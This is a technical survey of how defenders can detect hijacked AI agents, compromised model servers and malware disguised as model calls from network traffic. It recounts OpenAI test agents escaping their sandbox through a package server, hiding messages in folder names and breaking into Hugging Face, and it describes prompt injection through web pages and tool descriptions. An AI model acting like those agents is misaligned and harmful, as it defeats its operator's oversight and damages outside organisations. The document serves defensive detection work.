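# Detecting compromised AI agent fleets and model-serving endpoints from network traffic

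## What agents and model servers send over a network

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling tools, such as a database query, a shell command or a web request. The model usually runs on a separate model server, a machine or service that answers requests to it. Many organisations run agents in fleets, whose members often share a model, a software version and a set of permissions. An attacker who takes over one agent can do whatever that agent is permitted to do, and one who takes over the model server can steer every agent that relies on it. Because agents and servers work by exchanging messages, a takeover may leave traces in network traffic, which a defender can look for without installing anything on the machines.

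How much of an agent's activity a network observer can see depends on where the agent, its model and its tools run. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three properties: it reaches a language model, it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and it owns tools that act on its surroundings. Reaching a model normally produces network traffic, but not when the model runs on the same machine, and the tools may be local too. A network observer also cannot tell which program on a laptop opened a connection, and cannot see the laptop's traffic when its owner takes it home. If the agent runs in a vendor's cloud, the organisation's network carries the user's conversation with it and perhaps little else.

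### One session, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an AI purchasing agent at a manufacturing firm is asked whether the firm's bolt supplier has raised its prices since they signed the contract. The agent runs on a machine inside the firm, and its model runs at an outside provider. The contracts are in an internal database that the agent reaches through a tool server. All the model calls and tool calls the agent makes for this question form one session.

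The agent first looks up the provider's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. It then opens a connection, encrypts it with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the web's standard encryption layer, and makes a model call. The call carries much more than the question. Most model services keep no memory between calls, so the agent has to send the whole context each time. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, modified an open-source coding agent called Cline to log exactly what it sent. Each request held a long block of standing instructions and tool descriptions, then the full history, then the newest item. If S is the length of the standing block, p the new input at each turn and o the model's output, the length of the N-th request is

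$L_N = S + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(p_i + o_i) + p_N$

Suppose the purchasing agent's standing block is 12,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The session then needs three model calls:

| Model call | New input | Total sent | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question, 100 tokens | 12,100 | request to look up the contract, 80 |
| 2 | the contract record, 900 | 13,080 | request to fetch the supplier's price page, 60 |
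| 3 | text of the page, 6,000 | 19,140 | the answer, 300 |

The agent uploads 44,320 tokens, roughly 180 kilobytes of text, and gets 440 back. Ordinary chat is the reverse, with average replies between 1.5 and 6.3 times as long as average prompts in the public chatbot datasets that Ding and colleagues compiled. In their own agent runs, from May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about one token for every hundred it received. Prices and models have changed since, but agents still upload far more than they receive, and their uploads still grow from call to call. The imbalance in network traffic is smaller in bytes than in tokens, because a server that streams its answer wraps each fragment in extra text.

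The agent makes a tool call between the first and second model calls. It opens a second connection, to the firm's tool server, and sends the lookup using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for tool calls. Under the transport rules in MCP's *Streamable HTTP*, each message is its own web request, and the server replies with either a single block of structured text or a short stream of events. The client copies the request type and tool name into two headers, Mcp-Method and Mcp-Name, which a gateway can read without parsing the rest of the request.

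Model Context Protocol (2026), the version of the MCP standard released on 28 July, removed the opening handshake and the session identifier. Any copy of a tool server can now answer any request, which makes large deployments simpler to run, but defenders can no longer use the session identifier to link related tool calls. Each request still carries the name and version of the client software, but those may be identical across a whole fleet, so defenders have to reconstruct sessions from times, addresses and login credentials. Many MCP servers run as a subprocess on the agent's own machine, so their tool calls never cross the network.

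The agent then fetches a web page. It looks up the supplier's domain name, opens a third connection, sends a short request and downloads the page. A web search can produce quite different traffic. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded agents' traffic and activity logs on the same clock. In the session they chart, which used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with a model from DeepSeek, a web search produced mostly traffic to the model server, because the agent handed the search over to that server. A web fetch added DNS lookups and downloads from the site itself.

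After the third model call, the agent passes the answer to the user and the session ends. The agent opened three connections besides the user's own. Real sessions involve many more. Network equipment commonly summarises each connection in a flow, a record that lists the addresses, ports, times, packets and bytes. Li and colleagues collected 276,417 flows over 3,114 sessions, about 89 per session. The number varied with the task, from about 40 flows for tasks such as writing code to about 220 for tasks in which the agent operated applications.

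Some of that traffic has little to do with the task. According to Anthropic, the version of Claude Desktop that sends its model calls to another company's cloud still contacts Anthropic by default to send crash reports and usage data, check for updates and download a list of models. Its coding sessions also check each fetched domain with Anthropic. Administrators can switch off each of these connections, but a defender unaware of them may well mistake an update check for an intruder's traffic.

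### What an observer can read

What a defender can learn from the purchasing session depends on where they observe it. An observer on the network link, with no keys, gets only the metadata that encryption leaves visible: packet sizes, timing, direction and destination. This is commonly stored either as a packet trace, which keeps every packet, or as a flow record, which keeps only the totals. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) represents a packet trace as a list of triples of time, size and direction. If the agent holds one connection to the model provider open for all three calls, as many clients do, the flow record shows a single large upload and hides the step-by-step growth. However, flow records are small enough to keep for a whole organisation. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion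 Detection*, a survey by El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), attributes the growing reliance on them partly to encryption, which has made content inspection less useful.

The size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal what an agent is doing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) plotted encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. A web search produced two bursts, one for retrieval and one for the summary. Image generation produced a short text exchange, a wait and then a large transfer, while plain conversation produced nearly uniform traffic. The current TLS standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has no specific defence against this sort of analysis. It lets applications choose whether to pad their messages with dummy bytes, which slows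 communication and adds traffic.

Destinations are harder to identify from network traffic than they used to be. A TLS client normally opens a connection by sending the server's name in plain text. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues), a standard published in March 2026, specifies a way to encrypt that opening message. An observer can then see which hosting provider the client contacted, but not which of the provider's many sites. Unencrypted DNS queries can still reveal the name, as can an IP address that only one service uses. A firm can therefore still see the names if all its agents use its own DNS server.

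A gateway is a point that all tool calls or model calls pass through. It decrypts each message so that its content can be read, then encrypts it again before forwarding it. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, a personal blog series by McCanna, describes doing this to a single Claude Code session. The decrypted log contains the model calls, the usage reports and the full text of a fetched web page. A gateway for tool calls does not capture a web download that bypasses it.

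The model server's owner can read every model call, and because the agent resends its history each time, the owner can follow the whole session, but only as the agent reports it. If someone has altered the agent's software, the contract record in the second call may not be what the tool server returned, and the owner has no way to check. The three positions compare as follows for the purchasing session.

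| Step | Network observer without keys | Gateway for all the agent's traffic | Model server's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | provider's address, large and growing uploads, small replies | full prompts and outputs | full prompts and outputs |
| Contract lookup | a short exchange with the tool server | tool name, arguments, result | the request, then the result as the agent reports it |
| Fetch of the price page | DNS lookup, a new outside address, a download | page address and content | the page text as the agent reports it |

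### Three kinds of compromise

An agent or model server is compromised when it acts for someone other than its operator through stolen access, injected instructions or altered software. Malware can also pose as an agent or model server. These cases leave different traces in network traffic.

A hijacked agent is the organisation's own agent, on its usual machine and with its usual permissions, doing an attacker's work. Agents are vulnerable to this in a way older software was not, because a model reads instructions and data in the same stream of text. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or, as Canale and Soulis note, in the description of an MCP tool. In the purchasing session, the supplier's page is the obvious place to plant them. The download would look normal, but after the third model call the agent might make another tool call or connect to an address it has never used,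 instead of returning its answer.

A hijacked model server answers from the right address, but an attacker controls the machine, its software or the model. Defenders can look for connections that the server opens itself, since a machine that mostly answers requests has few reasons to open any. They can also watch the fleet, because if a server begins to return tool requests that no task calls for, every agent that uses it may change behaviour at about the same time. A server that behaves normally and hides stolen data in its answers is much harder to detect.

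Malware posing as an agent or a model server is an attacker's program that imitates the traffic of one, or sends its messages through a real model service, to blend in. Such a program often needs command and control, the channel through which an attacker directs compromised machines. An organisation that has approved a model provider has also approved a busy encrypted connection that few people inspect, and this connection can hide the channel. The resemblance can be close. Canale and Soulis argue that the pattern of processes and connections alone cannot separate an agent from the same program talking to some other service. Attackers have used versions of all three in recorded incidents.

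### Three families of detector

Signature detectors compare traffic with traces of known attacks, such as a particular address, file or sequence of bytes. They can detect an attack only if someone has already seen and recorded it. Encryption limits them most, because many signatures describe content.

Baseline detectors, or anomaly detectors, learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. They need past traffic that is free of compromise, and behaviour steady enough that a departure is a useful sign of compromise. The second condition is hard for agents to meet, because their next step depends on the text they have just read.

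The third family consists of classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples. They need many examples of both compromise and harmless activity, and the examples have to resemble the activity the classifier will be used on. Public data contains few real compromised agents, so researchers mostly create their own examples.

All three also depend on the unit of traffic being judged. El Mahdaouy and colleagues criticise the common practice of scoring each flow by itself, because evidence of an intrusion is often spread across many flows and machines over minutes or days. In the purchasing session, every flow could look normal by itself, but a connection to an unfamiliar address straight after a web fetch might look odd.

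### Scoring a detector

Researchers report results in several measures, and the choice can make the same detector look excellent or poor. One result from Li and colleagues is enough to define them all. They set aside 209 sessions for testing, 189 harmless and 20 malicious. In the malicious sessions the researchers had given the agent an attack task, such as breaking into a practice website, so these are stand-ins for hijacked agents and not the real thing. One of the 13 methods they tried was Deep Fingerprinting, a neural network built to recognise websites from encrypted traffic. Its published scores correspond to these counts, laid out in what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

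| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | 2 | 187 | 189 |
| Total | 19 | 190 | 209 |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 17 / 20 | 0.850 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 189 | 0.011 |
| Precision | 17 / 19 | 0.895 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.872 |
| Accuracy | (17 + 187) / 209 | 0.976 |
| Balanced accuracy | (17/20 + 187/189) / 2 | 0.920 |

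Recall is the share of real compromises that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined cases that are compromised. The base rate here is nearly one in ten, far higher than most networks will ever have, and the same detector has lower precision when compromises are rarer.

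F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. It does not count the 187 harmless sessions that the detector correctly left alone. Accuracy does count them, but most sessions were harmless, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 189 of the 209 sessions and score 0.904. One of the 13 methods got the same score while catching 3 of the 20 malicious sessions.

Balanced accuracy averages a detector's recall on each class, so with two classes, a detector that never raises an alert scores 0.5. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class. Both work with any number of classes. Pouryousef and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 97.7% for identifying which model wrote a reply from encrypted traffic. That is a strong result, but there were ten known models to choose from, so blind guessing would score 10%. Zhang and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.866 for picking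 the right agent out of 50. Both scores measure how well traffic identifies a model or agent, not what share of compromises a detector would catch.

The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to detectors that give each case a score. A defender picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The 20 malicious and 189 harmless sessions make 3,780 such pairs. If the malicious session scored higher in 3,591 of them, with no ties, the AUROC would be 0.95. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it includes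 performance at false positive rates too high for any security team to accept. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many malicious sessions they catch at one false alarm per thousand sessions.

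## What recorded compromises looked like on the network

Most of what researchers know about attacks on model servers comes from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Every request to a honeypot is suspicious because nobody has a legitimate reason to use one. Honeypots record what strangers try on an exposed server, but they normally run none of the strangers' code, so they cannot show how a real server's traffic changes after a takeover. That evidence comes from analysts who take captured malware apart and from the few victims who publish accounts of their compromises.

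### Honeypots posing as model servers

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, answers web requests on port 11434 and by default requires no password. Owners sometimes leave it open to the internet. To measure what happens then, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, built a honeypot that imitates Ollama with no model behind it. The simpler of its two versions gives fixed answers. The other keeps track of each visitor until 30 minutes pass without a request, and can answer the simple arithmetic and "repeat this word" prompts that visitors tend to send. Both delay their replies by amounts the team measured on a real server, including more than 50 extra seconds when a request names a model that is not in memory. The team ran one copy of each version in a Frankfurt data centre and another copy of each on a university network for 84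 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026.

The four honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

| What the visitor asked for | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Software version or details of the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| A change to the server's models (download, create, upload, delete) | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of this is scanning. More than half of the requests for answers were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, probably sent to check that a real model was replying. A few addresses also sent much of the traffic. One sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot, over a fifth of all the requests the team recorded, while the typical address sent a honeypot two or three.

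The smallest group, 45 addresses that sent all 3,832 download requests, is the most useful to a defender. A download request normally names a model, but most of these used an invented name, apparently to test whether the server would act on the request. Another 55 gave the path of a file on the server, such as one that might hold cloud credentials or login keys. Ten gave an internal address, and 17 gave an outside web address. Many of the outside addresses belonged to a callback service, which logs any machine that contacts it, so the attacker can see that the server will open connections on request. On a real server, a successful attempt would have produced an outgoing connection to a destination the server had never contacted before.

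Of the 121 requests to create a model, 29 reused the name of an official model and 27 included instructions for the model to ask for a Bitcoin donation. Others contained commands to install a cryptominer. Elzer and colleagues sort the attempts by tactic but give no overall count of attacks. They caution that research scanners also visit open servers and can send requests that look like an attacker's first steps.

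Ollama's web traffic is unencrypted unless its owner puts an encrypting server in front of it, so a sensor on the network link could read all of this. A rule could raise an alarm whenever a model server receives a request from an outside address to create or download a model, and it would need no training data. A shared list of bad addresses would help less, because about 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four honeypots and about 8% contacted all four.

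Akamai, a content-delivery and security company, caught an attack of this sort on its honeypot. The attacker's request to create a model contained an instruction to download and run an installer. The installer fetched a custom program that gives the attacker remote control of the machine and installs XMRig, a common cryptominer. Akamai's analysts worked out the later steps by examining the program and did not confirm them in a victim's traffic.

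A network sensor could see the inbound creation request, the download, and then steady traffic between the infected server and other machines. Defenders have no single command-and-control address to block, because the program joins a peer-to-peer network in which the machines relay messages for one another. It sends the mining traffic through the same network, so rules that look for ordinary mining connections miss it. Akamai advises defenders to look for unusual protocols instead, mainly outbound QUIC (an encrypted transport that many websites use) and unexpected WebSocket connections. That advice suits a model server better than an office network, where browsers routinely use QUIC.

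Other signs appear only on the machine. The program disguises its process as part of the operating system, keeps its files in memory and adds a scheduled task that restarts it every 15 minutes. It limits the miner to half the processor's capacity, so alerts for overloaded machines might never trigger.

### Attackers who want only the model

Some attackers use a server's model to plan attacks on other people and leave the server itself alone. The security company Symantec recorded such a case in the summer of 2026 on a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly searches for model servers, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for configuration files. One request contained the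 complete instructions for an attack agent, including about 74 tool definitions. The agent was to find new targets, steal credentials and install cryptominers, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, the honeypot received a request from a different address to decode a string that contained an installer for the cryptominer XMRig.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the honeypot ran none of it. The record therefore shows that somebody built the agent and sent it looking for models, but not that it ever succeeded. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* goes further, saying the agent installed miners and stole data, but it also notes that Symantec gave no number of victims. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs also caught three separate operators using its exposed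 Ollama and LiteLLM servers as the model behind their own tools. Two ran automated penetration-testing programs, and the third ran a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals.

A server borrowed in this way would show few of the usual signs. The attacker's own machines do the scanning and the break-ins, so the server opens no new connections, and a sensor that watches only outbound connections would miss the abuse. The long requests and short replies look just like a legitimate agent's. The server's owner could notice an unfamiliar caller, or that the machine is busy when the owner's own agents are idle.

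### Malware that imitates a model call

Researchers at Akamai also found a remote-control program that hides its command-and-control traffic behind the web path /v1/chat/completions, which OpenAI introduced for model calls and many other providers copied. The program first tries to connect directly to a fixed address. If that fails, it sends web requests using that path to a small program hosted on Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud service.

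The malware imitates only the path of a normal request. A normal request carries a credential in its Authorization header, the name of a model and a list of messages. The malware's request has none of these, only a block of scrambled text, and the reply contains scrambled commands instead of a model's answer. To test whether this difference could be used for detection, Akamai examined 151 endpoints with the same path in its customers' traffic. All of them resembled the standard format, although some used different field names, such as "query" for "messages".

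Only a gateway could make this check on an encrypted connection, because an observer without the keys would see just a connection to a large cloud provider. An attacker could also evade the check easily by adding the three missing fields. Akamai mentions another piece of malware, LameHug, which used a real model on Hugging Face to write its commands, and a format check would probably have found nothing wrong with those requests. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test by the security company Darktrace, which showed that control traffic and stolen data can travel through a model provider's own service. The destination alone therefore does not show whether a connection is harmless.

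Akamai found its sample while searching for malware that uses language models, and antivirus tools had already flagged the file as malicious. Akamai names no victim, so nobody has shown that a network sensor detected this program in use.

### Attacks on real victims

The clearest network record from a real victim concerns a cryptominer. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a Darktrace customer that ran LiteLLM, a program that forwards model calls from many applications to model providers, on a machine in Amazon's cloud. The machine had permission to use Amazon's model service and accepted remote logins from any internet address.

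The network sensor first recorded many short inbound login attempts, mostly from one address. The machine then downloaded 3.42 MB over an unencrypted connection from an address that appeared to host XMRig. A few minutes later, on 12 June 2026, it connected to a mining pool, a service that hands out mining work and collects the results, and then reconnected repeatedly. These connections used port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and each would have looked ordinary on its own. They stood out because of their destination, their number and the lack of similar connections in the machine's past traffic.

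Darktrace had no logs from the machine, so it could not confirm whether any of the login attempts succeeded or how the miner started. A day later, the customer's cloud logs showed one of its accounts trying to list and call models from an address in Vietnam, though the account had mostly been active from Amazon addresses. Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to link the two events. The calls to the cloud service would not have appeared in the gateway's traffic.

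Attackers can use stolen credentials without creating any traffic on the victim's network, because the model calls go straight from their machines to the provider. The evidence is then in the provider's logs and on the bill. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers used up victims' model access. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that in one of them a botnet, a group of machines under an attacker's control, made millions of model calls in about 24 hours with leaked credentials. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a day.

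Google's analysts judge that the frameworks attackers currently use to carry out intrusions with AI agents "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Darktrace's investigations of one such framework, ARTEX, support this only in part. Several customers' devices contacted outside servers at regular intervals, scanned for other devices or contacted servers linked to ARTEX. In a cloud intrusion, however, Darktrace found no matching control traffic. The attacker used a stolen identity to list keys and change security rules, and only the combination of those actions in the customer's cloud environment pointed to an intrusion.

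### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which runs a public site where people share models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a set of exercises they were working on. Their traffic is probably the best public stand-in for that of a hijacked fleet, because they used an attacker's methods for ends their operator had not intended. They were not hijacked in the usual sense, since no outsider directed them.

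The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct route to the internet. They used Artifactory, an internal server that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside, as a relay. A sensor beside a sandbox would have recorded only connections to an approved internal server. The new destinations appeared in the package server's outbound traffic and included a public bug tracker, a web testing service and a site that takes screenshots of web pages. The agents also left one another messages on the package server, at first in files and later in folder names, and the full text of those requests contained sentences where package names belong.

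OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before and after the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to find open services | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | The package server had stopped working under heavy agent traffic | Staff found signs of a takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
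| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls by roles that belonged to the package server | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first of these alarms was correct and came about two weeks before the agents ran code at Hugging Face. Staff may have read it as normal because machines used for hacking practice normally scan. OpenAI later said that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and the system relies on text that only the model's operator can read.

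On the way to Hugging Face, the agents took over a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, and used it as an outside base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face notes that this base had no direct network path to the company's internal machines. The agents instead uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's own processing machines, called workers, run the agents' code. In network traffic, the entry looked like one of the many uploads the site receives all day.

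OpenAI counts 41 workers on which the agents ran code. The control program they installed fetched a command file every five seconds and uploaded the results. Both the commands and the results were stored in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, which a machine processing datasets would be expected to contact. Requests every five seconds were more unusual. A worker that kept to this schedule for a full day would request the same file 17,280 times, and a detector that recorded every connection could spot this from times and destinations alone. If the worker reused one long connection, a flow record would hide the pattern. The uploads were a second clue, provided that workers normally read datasets and seldom write to them.

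The stolen data took similar routes. The agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to another public dataset. Uploads of about 3 MB each would be hard to notice on a site that stores datasets. The agents also fetched a private 731 MB file from the Modal container with a forged credential, which would have made the transfer look like a user's download. They then used stolen credentials to add the container to Hugging Face's virtual private network, the encrypted network its staff use to reach internal systems.

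Willison (2026), commenting on Hugging Face's technical timeline, notes that the agents wrote an address directly into their code when DNS was an obstacle, and that they ran Tailscale, a private networking program, to help carry data out. A defender who watched only DNS lookups would have missed the connections to the hard-coded address.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a language model that sorts security alerts. The intrusion became apparent only from several signals together, and the company did not specify how many of them came from the network. Afterwards it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so slow escalation may have delayed its response.

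Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed the attack from a log of the attacker's actions containing more than 17,000 events. Fortune (2026) reports 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. Failed attempts could be a useful sign, because refused logins and rejected requests are rare in most servers' normal work. Much of the other evidence was on the machines or in identity logs. Elastic, which sells detection software, matched each stage of the attack to signs a defender could monitor, such as a data-processing program suddenly starting a command shell or reading a credential file. It does not claim that its rules would have caught everything.

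Network names helped establish who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. While investigating, it had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence, and neither could see the other's traffic.

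### Visible signs by case

In the table, "unknown" means the published accounts give no evidence either way. A sensor needs readable traffic to spot an unusual path or a malformed request, while flow records can reveal the other signs. The table covers the defender's own network. For Hugging Face, it separates the two companies because their sensors would have recorded different things.

| Case | Evidence | New destinations | Outbound volume | Unusual request paths | Malformed requests | Scanning |
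|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OllamaDrama | Honeypot | None; no code ran | None | Strangers creating and downloading models | File paths and web addresses as model names | Inbound, most of the traffic |
| Ollama cryptominer | Honeypot and malware analysis | Many peers | Unknown | A stranger creating a model | Commands inside a model definition | Unknown |
| Symantec's attack agent | Honeypot | None; no code ran | None | Probes for configuration files | Unknown | Inbound |
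| Malware imitating a model call | Malware sample | A program on a public cloud | Unknown | None; the path is a standard one | No credential, model name or messages | Unknown |
| LiteLLM gateway | Real victim | Download site and mining pool | Many connections; bytes unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inbound login attempts |
| Stolen model credentials | Real victims | None | None; the calls bypass the victim | None | None | None |
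| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | Real incident | Outside sites, through the package server | Unknown; internal traffic overloaded the package server | Folders with messages for names | Forged credentials and crafted requests | Internal port sweep |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | Real victim | Few; control ran through its own public site | Small uploads, one larger download | Workers writing to a public dataset | Crafted dataset files | A listing of about 54 internal clusters and services |

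## Finding the agents and model servers on a network

Defenders need to know what a machine normally does to recognize a new destination or an unexpected upload as a warning sign. They can't learn this for machines they don't know about, so they first need an inventory of agents and model servers. Inventories tend to have gaps. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which half had at least one MCP server installed, and some of those servers were missing from central records. The vendor sells discovery tools and has a reason to stress the gap, but employees do install agents without asking anyone.

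### Destination names

The easiest method checks the names in DNS logs and the server names that TLS clients send in plain text against a list of known model services. Canale and Soulis's list from November 2026 has 184 entries, and only 50 of them belong to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Others belong to aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one interface, to platforms that host openly available models, and to relays, which offer a provider's service under another name. Most agent software lets users switch between these routes by changing one setting, so an agent that stops contacting its usual provider may have moved to a relay.

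The method misses any service that is not on the list. Microsoft says its discovery tool, which recognises more than 31,000 applications, cannot find one outside its catalogue. Lists also go out of date. An earlier version of Canale and Soulis's list lacked the IPv6 addresses that Anthropic publishes for its model service. A match alone proves little, because an approved application and an employee's home-made script look the same if they call the same provider.

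Server names are also getting harder to see, because clients can now encrypt them with the method Rescorla and colleagues specified, and a program can bypass the firm's DNS server by sending its queries through an encrypted service. The IP address is still visible, and it identifies Anthropic because the company has its own address ranges. But in Canale and Soulis's tests, OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the aggregator OpenRouter all used content-delivery networks, whose addresses many unrelated sites share.

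### TLS client fingerprints

A defender can also try to recognise the program that opens a connection. A TLS client first sends a Client Hello message, which lists the encryption methods (ciphers) and optional features (extensions) it supports. Programs built on the same TLS library usually send similar lists. JA3, an early fingerprinting method, condenses the TLS version, ciphers, extensions and elliptic-curve settings into a short hash.

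JA3 keeps the extensions in the order the client sent them, and in January 2023 Chrome began to shuffle that order. Fastly's *A first look at Chrome's TLS ClientHello permutation in the wild* puts the number of possible orders at nearly 15 factorial, about $10^{12}$, so practically every Chrome connection now has its own JA3. Its successor, JA4, sorts the lists before hashing them and splits the fingerprint into three parts: a readable summary, a hash of the ciphers, and a hash of the extensions and signature methods. For example, the summary t13d1516h2 means TLS 1.3 over TCP to a named server, with 15 ciphers, 16 extensions, and HTTP/2 as the preferred web protocol. The split helps when a client varies only one thing. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes an internet scanner that keeps changing its single cipher, which produces many unrelated JA3 values but changes only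 the middle part of its JA4.

Two studies from 2026 tested how well these fingerprints identify agents that browse the web, and both found that they mostly identify the browser. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up decoy websites and sent agents, older automation tools and ordinary browsers to visit them. They trained classifiers to name the visiting tool from different kinds of evidence:

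| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JA4 alone | 45% |
| IP address and network owner alone | 60% |
| Both | 81% |
| Browser properties, such as screen size and permissions | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

Agents running on the researchers' own machines shared their most common JA4 with a person's Chrome browser. Agents in a vendor's cloud were easier to tell apart, and the classifier recognised ChatGPT's agent every time from JA4 alone. A network sensor can't achieve the best scores because they require browser properties, which are collected by running a script on a page the agent visits. The test data was a random fifth of the same recordings, so scores may be lower on other machines.

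In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six web agents 30 times each and got nearly identical Chrome-style Client Hellos. The clearest difference was the cipher order, which split the agents into groups of four and two. Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, sets that order according to whether the processor has built-in support for a common cipher. The split therefore probably reflects the machines the agents ran on, and a detection rule based on it would sort computers by processor rather than by agent.

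A JA4 value can still be informative when it is unusual for the machine. If an accountant's laptop contacts a model provider with the fingerprint of a programming library, somebody should find out which program is responsible. But a single program can produce several normal values. The agent OpenClaw had one fingerprint when it drove Chrome and another when it fetched pages through a Python library. JA4 also changes with the transport protocol and with whether the client resumes an earlier connection.

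### The shape of the traffic

Packet sizes and timing carry more information than the opening message. Pouryousef and colleagues built a benchmark of 60,000 conversations by giving ten models 60 prompts each in 100 separate sessions. A model server usually streams its answer in small pieces, so a model's speed and the way it divides text into tokens affect the size and spacing of the packets. They measured this mainly through bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction. On prompts that the classifier had not seen in training, it identified the model 94.2% of the time using burst measurements alone and 95.7% using all 168 measurements. Both figures are below the paper's headline figure of 97.7%.

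The classifier could even distinguish two models built on the same base, one of which had extra training on scientific text. It may therefore be useful for more than inventory, because a sudden change in a known server's traffic pattern may mean the server is running a different model. An ordinary update would cause the same change, so a defender would need the server's maintenance records to interpret it.

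The same benchmark includes runs in which teams of two to five agents worked on one of ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining or contract analysis. The paper's summary reports 2,838 of these runs and up to 90.7% accuracy in identifying the kind of task. Its methods section reports 3,970 usable runs, and its detailed results show accuracy of about 85% and 86% for two ways of organising the team, so the 90.7% may come from a different subset. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised one way and tested on teams organised the other way.

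For inventory work, these scores are optimistic. The classifier chose only among models or tasks it had trained on, and the data contained no ordinary web traffic. The benchmark therefore shows that model servers differ from one another, but not that a sensor could pick one out among video calls and software updates. All the models ran on the researchers' own hardware. Every agent team used the same small Llama model, and the researchers captured the traffic inside the machine. A commercial provider's changing load and shared network might make the patterns harder to recognize. The researchers also assumed that an observer can tell where each conversation starts and ends. Even in the laboratory, rewording the prompts cut accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%.

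AgentPrint, which Zhang and colleagues built to tell 50 agents apart, came closer to real conditions because it used encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. It counts packets and bytes in short time slices and passes the counts to a neural network. The median F1 stayed above 0.80 when the test included agents that were not in the training data. However, the team wrote its prompts to trigger each agent's special function, and the traffic looks much like any other chat when someone asks, for example, an email-writing agent a casual health question.

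### Scanning for open model servers

Model servers listen for requests, so a defender can find them by scanning the usual ports, such as 11434 for Ollama, 1234 for LM Studio and 8000 for vLLM, on every address the organisation owns. An open port is not enough evidence, since many other programs use port 8000. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counted a server as confirmed only if it gave the expected reply and showed that it held a model. It confirmed one exposed Ollama server among the home and office gateways it examined.

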